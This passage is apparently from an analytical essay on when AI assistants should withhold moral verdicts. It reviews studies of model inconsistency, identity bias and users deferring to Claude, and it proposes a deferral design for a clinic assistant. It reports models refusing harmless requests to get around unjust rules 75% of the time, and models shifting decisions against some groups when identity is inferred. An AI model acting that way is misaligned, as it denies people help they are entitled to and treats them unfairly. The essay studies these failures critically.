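| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.1% | 61.0% | 0.8% |
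| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 96.6% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.2% | 58.5% |
| o3 | 97.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% |

Seven of the 12 models usually refused to shoot. Li and colleagues consider this inconsistent, since the same models had readily sacrificed an android in the other two problems. But many people distinguish between failing to save someone and killing them to obtain something useful. The models' answers are consistent with this distinction, though the answers alone don't show that the models follow it.

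GPT-4.1 mini chose to shoot the android every time, while GPT-4.1 did so in only 6 of 118 answers. Each model was consistent or nearly so, yet they almost always disagreed. Consistent answers from one model therefore don't show that the reasons settle the question, and they can hide how hard the choice is.

The main test uses six chapters of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with 30 decisions that set human interests against those of androids. Three of the researchers rated each option for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. Nine of the 12 models behaved significantly differently when given the game's images and dialogue than when given a short text version of the same choice. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.293 for obedience with its thinking mode on and 0.459 with it off, and its choices were slightly less consistent with thinking on when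 the order of the options changed.

The three ratings leave out one side of some conflicts. In the scene where the android can shoot another android for information, shooting scores +1 for harmlessness and +1 for obedience, because it helps protect humans and completes the mission. Not shooting scores −1 on both. Self-preservation covers only the acting android's existence, so the victim's life has no rating. On this scale the reasons don't conflict, and declining to shoot counts as two mistakes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined in the short version of the problem, it objected to treating androids as tools without value, a reason the ratings don't cover.

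### When the model has to work out who someone is

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, looked for a different kind of instability in June 2026. They suspected that models treat people fairly when a question looks like a test of fairness, and less fairly when it doesn't. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, one of which is better for a particular person in the story. Each model answered in three conditions:

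1. The text says nothing about anyone's gender or race.
2. It states them outright, for example that person B is a Hispanic man.
3. It gives a logic puzzle from which the model has to work them out.

The 14 models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 VL 8B, Qwen3 235B and Command R7B. The researchers left Command R7B out of the main comparison because 91.3% of its replies were not among the permitted answers.

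After favouring the person in the first condition, models switched to the other option 4.4 percentage points more often when they learned who the person was from the hardest puzzles than from plain labels. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Twelve of the 13 models got gender and race right from the puzzles more than 93% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 switched against men in 17.5% of cases with labels and 35.2% with puzzles, while GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 235B became more favourable overall.

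Shafiei and colleagues argue that a general disturbance, such as the effort of solving a puzzle, would have increased both kinds of switch equally. The results for Llama 3.2 3B cast some doubt on this, since adding any story moved that model's answers in one direction, towards breaking moral rules. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the colour of each person's hat, would help separate the effect of identity from the effect of solving a puzzle.

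Their standard of moral safety is also weaker than it sounds. A model meets it by giving the same answer with labels as with puzzles, so a model that always switched against Hispanic people would meet it. Race is not a reason for or against either option in these dilemmas, so it is better to compare a model's answers with those it gave in the first condition. Some models fail this comparison even with plain labels. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a net shift of about 13 points in favour of women when labels identified them.

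### Conflicting reasons or a sensitive word?

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant reads a patient's message about hurting his colleague and replies that it can't help. It may have found strong reasons both for and against helping, or it may have reacted only to the word "hurt" and would have refused even if no reasons conflicted. The reply looks the same either way, so the doctor can't infer from it that the case is hard.

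A designer can separate the two by varying the words and the reasons independently. Here are four messages the patient could send:

| | Violent words | No violent words |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons conflict | He says he will hurt her and asks the assistant to tell nobody | He says she won't be a problem after tonight and asks the assistant to tell nobody |
| Reasons don't conflict | He says he is afraid he will hurt her and asks the clinic to warn her | He asks for a later appointment |

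In the bottom left message, the patient has released the clinic from its promise, so there is no reason against giving the warning. An assistant that abstains because of the conflict would abstain in the top row and answer in the bottom row. One that reacts to violent words would decline in the left column and answer in the right. Neither would answer the top left message, so that message can't distinguish them, although a tester would probably think of it first.

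Asking the assistant why it declined is less reliable. Its explanation may sound sensible, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a model's explanation may only rationalise a verdict it has already given.

None of the five experiments varied both things while also letting the model decline freely.

| Study | Stayed the same | Changed | Could the model decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Form of the question | The patients' attributes | In one part, with a coin flip or similar |
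| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | The central dispute | Wording, point of view, instructions | Yes, with a label or in free text |
| Shaw and colleagues | The moral question | An unrelated text or picture | Only in the Reddit disputes |
| Li and colleagues | The choice | Text version or game scene | No |
| Shafiei and colleagues | The dilemma and each person's identity | How the model learns the identity | Only by breaking the answer format |

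The kidney study comes closest to testing whether a model's indecision depends on the conflicting reasons. It keeps the form of the question the same, so a model that chose a coin flip mainly when one patient was younger and the other drank less would be responding to the conflict. The Reddit study changes the wording while keeping the dispute the same. A researcher could combine the two approaches by rewording the kidney cases in several ways and checking whether the model still chooses a coin flip for the same pairs of patients.

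The puzzle study is not suited to detecting a reaction to sensitive words, because its puzzles remove only the direct statement that a particular person is a Hispanic woman and still contain words like "Hispanic" and "woman". If a model behaves differently, it is reacting to that statement and not to the words themselves. The study also counts any reply outside the permitted answers as an abstention, so Command R7B's 91.3% abstention rate could include principled refusals, reactions to a mention of race and failures to follow the format. The automated judge in *AbstentionBench* has a similar limitation, because it does not identify the cause of an abstention.

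Leaving abstentions out can also distort a comparison between conditions. Suppose a model answers only 10 of 100 dilemmas when the labels are plain, because it avoids the sensitive ones, and answers 95 when it has to solve a puzzle first. Its decisions might look less fair with puzzles only because they now include sensitive dilemmas it had avoided. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the dilemmas the model answered in both conditions and reporting the abstention rates alongside the decisions.

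The clinic could run the four-message test itself before letting the assistant talk to patients. It would need several versions of each message, including some told by a relative, because changing the point of view altered nearly a quarter of the Reddit verdicts. The clinic should also let the assistant reply in its own words. If the only options were "warn" and "keep the confidence", the clinic would not find out when the assistant would have called the doctor.

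## When abstaining is justified and what it should consist of

Testing can show the clinic when its assistant calls the doctor, but it can't establish whether those calls are justified. An assistant that abstains could have given a verdict, so anyone who wanted one can fairly ask why it didn't. People give four main reasons for abstaining, which support quite different responses.

### No correct verdict to give

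The first argument is that a system should not invent an answer:

1. In some conflicts, the reasons do not favour either option.
2. If a system names one option anyway, users will believe that the reasons favour it.
3. A system should not lead users to believe something false.
4. So in those conflicts, it should not name an option.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares such a system to well-meaning parents who choose a good career for their child. The career isn't a mistake, but a child who always followed their advice would become the person the parents wanted. Chang thinks forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and that acting on such rankings at scale amounts to misalignment.

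The best objection is to premise 2. An assistant can say that Lisbon and Barcelona are equally defensible and that it is picking Lisbon only because the user asked it to pick. A defender of the premise can reply that users may still hear a recommendation, especially when the choice is more serious than a holiday. That is a reason to explain the pick carefully or leave it to the user, but it doesn't justify silence. "Either is permissible" is a verdict, and a user who hears only "I can't judge that" may keep looking for a deciding fact that doesn't exist. If the reasons yield no verdict, the system has nothing to withhold and should report that they yield none.

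### Leaving people to judge for themselves

The second argument applies even when a correct verdict exists and the system knows it:

1. It is better for people to reach moral judgements by weighing the reasons than by taking someone's word.
2. When a chatbot gives a verdict, people tend to take its word.
3. So a chatbot should help people weigh the reasons and keep its verdict to itself.

Philosophers call the first premise pessimism about moral testimony. Someone who gives up meat only because a friend says eating it is wrong seems to be missing something, while someone who takes a friend's word about train times does not. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) defends a moderate version of the premise but argues that the major explanations of it, including those based on understanding and autonomy, fail. That makes it hard to say how much a user loses by hearing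 a verdict, or when other benefits outweigh the loss.

Some experimental evidence supports the second premise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it gave reasons, and also when the researchers attributed it to a moral advisor. The researchers conclude that people follow the advice because the dilemma is hard, not because the chatbot argues well. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) describe more limited deference in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

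A critic can object that a verdict need not replace a person's own thinking. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output in expert domains as one reason alongside the rest of their evidence, so an assistant could give its verdict and leave the user to weigh it. But users may not weigh it, since adding reasons to ChatGPT's advice was not what made people follow it. An assistant could instead set out the reasons first and give its own view only if the user still wants it. This takes the argument into account and still gives a second opinion to anyone who has thought about the question and wants one.

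### Claude as a moral arbiter

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest study of how people use a chatbot for moral judgements. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three risks. For value judgements, "moderate" means the user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong, and "severe" means the user systematically hands moral judgement over to it. The researchers grouped summaries of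 similar conversations so they could describe the patterns without reading individual chats.

| Risk to the user's value judgements | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | About 1 in 2,100 |

These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with about 8% rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

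In one group of severe cases, users asked over dozens or hundreds of messages whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. In another group, Claude divided the blame for disputes by percentage. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. But approval fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Training a model on immediate approval might therefore teach it to give verdicts that people later regret. A standard preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, did not consistently discourage such verdicts in the researchers'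 tests.

The study's rating scale assumes that withholding verdicts is better, so the results do not show that it is. The scale rates Claude "none" only if Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. If a woman repeatedly asks whether her husband is wrong to hit her, and Claude says yes each time, the scale could count this against Claude. The researchers make an exception for people in acute crises, whose immediate safety should come first.

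The study measures risk, not harm. In the main sample, it found no conversation in which a user visibly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, though people may not notice this or may not return to tell Claude. The check on the ratings was also lenient, because it counted Opus's rating as a match if it was within one level of a person's. Over 95% of Opus's ratings met that standard, but a program that rated everything "mild" would also meet it for every conversation except those that people had rated "severe". The rates are therefore rough, and they apply only to Claude. The study does support the second premise for some users, who repeatedly ask for verdicts and accept them without much thought.

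### Public disputes

The third argument is that a model should not take sides because it influences so many people and nobody elected its developer. If a million people ask one model whether abortion should be legal and it gives them all the same answer, it pushes them all in one direction, whereas a friend's opinion influences only a few people, who also have other friends who disagree. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments* similarly warns that chatbots give developers considerable power over people's moral judgements.

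The main objection to abstaining is that presenting both sides also influences people. Someone has to choose which sides to include, and a balanced summary of a lopsided question misleads readers. One reply is to limit abstention to disputes that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. An AI system can state that a vaccine is safe without taking a position on whether the state should make it compulsory.

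A ban on moral advice would be hard to apply evenly because, as the ChatGPT study points out, a chatbot may fail to recognise a moral question. It might decline to discuss euthanasia and then tell someone how to divide an inheritance between two sisters, without any sign that this is also a moral question.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

If the assistant warns the colleague and the patient loses his job, the patient can demand an explanation from somebody. The premises of the fourth argument are that a decision that seriously affects a person needs someone who can answer for it, and that a machine cannot answer for anything. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the related claim that what a machine tells us can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Shaw and colleagues conclude from their experiments with irrelevant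 texts that it may be more useful to hold designers, developers and users responsible than the models themselves. They advise particular caution in settings where upsetting material is common, such as counselling, and the clinic's assistant works in such a setting.

There are two strong objections. The first is the "Better Decision Argument", described by Cox (2026) in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, which holds that people have a right only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If the assistant judges threats more accurately than the doctor, the colleague may be safer without her. The second is that a human can be present without really deciding. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour adds little beyond her name in the file. Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against the trap of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's failings,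 because a combined system is more than the sum of its parts.

Both objections have partial answers. Accountability doesn't require a person to decide each case, because the clinic's managers can answer for a rule they adopted in advance for the assistant to follow. A person who does decide each case needs enough time, information and authority to decide differently from the assistant. If the clinic can't give the doctor these, deferring to her only shifts the blame to her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes research on "meaningful human control", which concerns how much influence and awareness such a person should have.

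### Chang's proposal to halt

Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and await human input, which turns the first two arguments into a design. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the machine should not flip a coin when the options are on a par, because something in the relation between them always rules out picking at random. Nothing in the relation between the options rules it out if the machine is uncertain which is better, if they cannot be compared, or if the question is vague.

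A person facing such a choice can gain a new reason for one option by committing to it. Someone who commits to philosophy, for example, then has more reason to become a philosopher than a lawyer. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's claim that a machine could predict such a commitment but could not make it for the person. If the machine acted on its prediction, nobody would have made the commitment.

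Chang is leading a project to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a hiring program that would flag candidates who are on a par. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most and help adjust the program. The team is also developing an app that takes users through the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they can commit to. The project was planned to last one year and uses simplified models.

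Wang replies that halting would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, whose planner chooses a path at every time step. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems, and would therefore focus on identifying hard choices where they are neither very frequent nor very urgent.

People can also give their input earlier. With donated livers, for example, policymakers make the hard choice once, when they pick an allocation rule. The rule then ranks the patients whenever an organ arrives, so nobody has to stop to decide while a liver deteriorates. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes saving time another way, by having a slow system that weighs moral arguments train a faster one to act. That would not satisfy Chang unless people also made the commitments.

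Who receives a hard choice matters as much as when the machine halts. When someone asks which career to follow, halting returns the choice to the person who will live with it. But in the clinic, the doctor's commitment would determine what happens to the patient and the colleague. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should be able to object to its design, and that developers should not make hard choices on their behalf. The proposal also depends on the machine detecting hard choices, and language models express indecision far less often than people do. Dickerson and colleagues point out that indecision can show that a person needs to deliberate further, so a model that rarely expresses it may not halt when it should.

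### What silence costs

As noted earlier, an assistant that does nothing has in practice kept the patient's confidence, as the patient wanted. More generally, abstaining favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. The designer can choose what the assistant does in the meantime, so this isn't a decisive objection, but the designer has to make that choice and defend it.

Abstaining can also deprive people of help they need. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, even when the help could not be used for harm and the model had discussed what was wrong with the rule. Some of these refusals may be verdicts that breaking rules is wrong rather than abstentions, but the user gets no help either way. The cases were synthetic, so the figure doesn't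 measure how often models turn away real users. A defender of abstention can reply that some caution is justified when a mistake would be grave, but this doesn't cover requests where helping carries little risk.

A third objection is that a system can act on a view while officially having none. For example, a self-driving car's planner follows the weights its engineers chose, but Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risks. The manufacturer could truthfully say that it has taken no position on how to balance the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, even though the car does this thousands of times a day. The remedy is to publish the weights, or at least to describe the trade-offs they produce.

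People can also provoke abstention on purpose. Suppose the assistant is about to warn the colleague, and the patient writes that the colleague knows he is joking because they always talk like this. If the assistant abstains whenever it can't refute an objection, the patient can stop the warning with one sentence. A company could also keep a public question "disputed" by paying people to dispute it. The assistant shouldn't ignore objections, because the patient may be telling the truth. It should ask what evidence supports the objection and whether the verdict would change if the objection were true. Until it has an answer, it should not switch to the course the objector wants.

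### Matching the response to the cause

The right response depends on what is preventing a verdict, or on what makes it wrong for the assistant to give one.

| What the assistant finds | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact it can obtain would settle the question | Ask for the fact and say how the answer would matter | Has the patient released the clinic from its promise? |
| A public dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts | Present both sides and state the agreed facts plainly | Should the law require clinics to report threats? |
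| Both options are permissible | Say so and let the user choose | Should the patient first talk to a counsellor or to his manager? |
| The choice seriously affects someone else, and the clinic has not authorised the assistant to make it | Defer to a named person | Should the clinic warn the colleague? |
| The reasons don't conflict, or one clearly wins | Give the verdict | Is it wrong for the patient to hurt her? |

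The last row is easy to overlook. An assistant that must defer on whether to warn the colleague can still tell the patient that hurting the colleague would be wrong. A single conversation may contain questions from every row, so the assistant should classify each one separately.

A designer also needs a rule for cases that seem to fit more than one row. The assistant should usually ask for a fact first, because the answer may remove the conflict. But it should not delay a deferral if someone could be harmed while it waits for a reply.

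### Handing over a decision in time

In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a self-driving car can respond to a conflict. It can resolve the conflict itself, delegate it by making someone else responsible for resolving it, or transfer control of the vehicle. Delegation is close to what we have called deferral. For example, the driver can decide whether to accept a longer route while the car keeps steering.

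Developers set the limits in advance. In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control. Each exit condition specifies the authority that takes over.

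Rakow and colleagues propose an architecture for handing over a conflict safely, but do not report a test of it. The car estimates the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. It explains the conflict in terms that suit the recipient. Afterwards it records any new or unresolved conflict so that the people who write the rules can improve them.

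They also recommend looking for conflicts before anyone uses the system, since developers can sometimes remove them. Suppose a car legally overtakes cyclists at a distance that frightens them, and cannot detect their fear. Developers could give it better sensors, forbid close overtaking or let journeys take longer. The clinic has an even simpler remedy, which is to tell future patients that their messages are confidential unless someone is in danger. The promise would then be no reason to keep a threat secret, although the clinic would still owe the current patient what it originally promised him.

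### A morning at the clinic

Suppose the patient sends his threat at 8:00 and the colleague leaves for work at 8:40. A message may take five minutes to reach her, so 8:35 is the last useful moment for a decision.

1. At 8:01, the assistant tells the patient that hurting her would be wrong, and asks whether he is safe and what he meant. It doesn't promise him that nobody else will hear of the threat.
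2. At 8:02, without waiting for his reply, it calls the duty doctor. If she hasn't answered by 8:15, it calls her deputy.
3. It sends the doctor the patient's exact words, the reasons for and against a warning, and the facts that could settle the matter, such as whether he has made threats before. It adds that she has until 8:35 and tells her what will happen if she doesn't answer.
4. At 8:35, if nobody has decided, it carries out the fallback that the clinic chose in advance.

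The fallback could be to give the partial warning discussed earlier, asking the colleague to stay at home without saying why, though she may guess who is involved. A clinic that valued confidentiality more might choose to stay silent. Either way, the clinic's managers are responsible for the fallback. It doesn't settle whether the colleague was entitled to a full warning, which the doctor can still decide later.

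It is less obvious whether the assistant should tell the doctor what it would have decided. Its view might be useful, but people tend to follow advice on dilemmas even when it comes without reasons, and a doctor who just followed the assistant's view would add little. The clinic could have the assistant record its verdict before calling the doctor and show it to her only after she has answered. If they disagree and there is time, she can reconsider. The clinic can also use the record to check later whether the fallback or the wording of the summary favoured the assistant's view, which addresses the objection that the assistant conceals it.

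### Checking for needless abstention

For each abstention, the log should record the question, the cause, the response, who decided and when, what the assistant did in the meantime, and what happened afterwards. The clinic can then look for kinds of cases where deferring achieved nothing. For example, if the assistant deferred 40 times when the patient had asked the clinic to warn someone, and the doctor ordered the warning within a minute every time, the clinic should let the assistant give those warnings itself.

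Agreement is weaker evidence when the reasons really conflict. If the doctor and the assistant agreed in 38 of 40 such cases, the other two may be the ones that justify asking her. The doctor and the assistant may also both have been wrong in some of the 38, so the clinic should have someone else review a sample of those cases.

The log can't show how the assistant would handle cases that haven't come up, so the clinic also needs prepared tests. *Blind Refusal* included controls in which the rule was just, to make sure that a model that learned to help people evade unjust rules would still refuse harmful requests. The clinic could mix cases that have a clear answer with cases that call for deferral, and score the two groups separately. An assistant that always defers would then fail every case with a clear answer, even though it got every deferral case right. Patients' ratings are a poor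 substitute for such tests, because Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgement.
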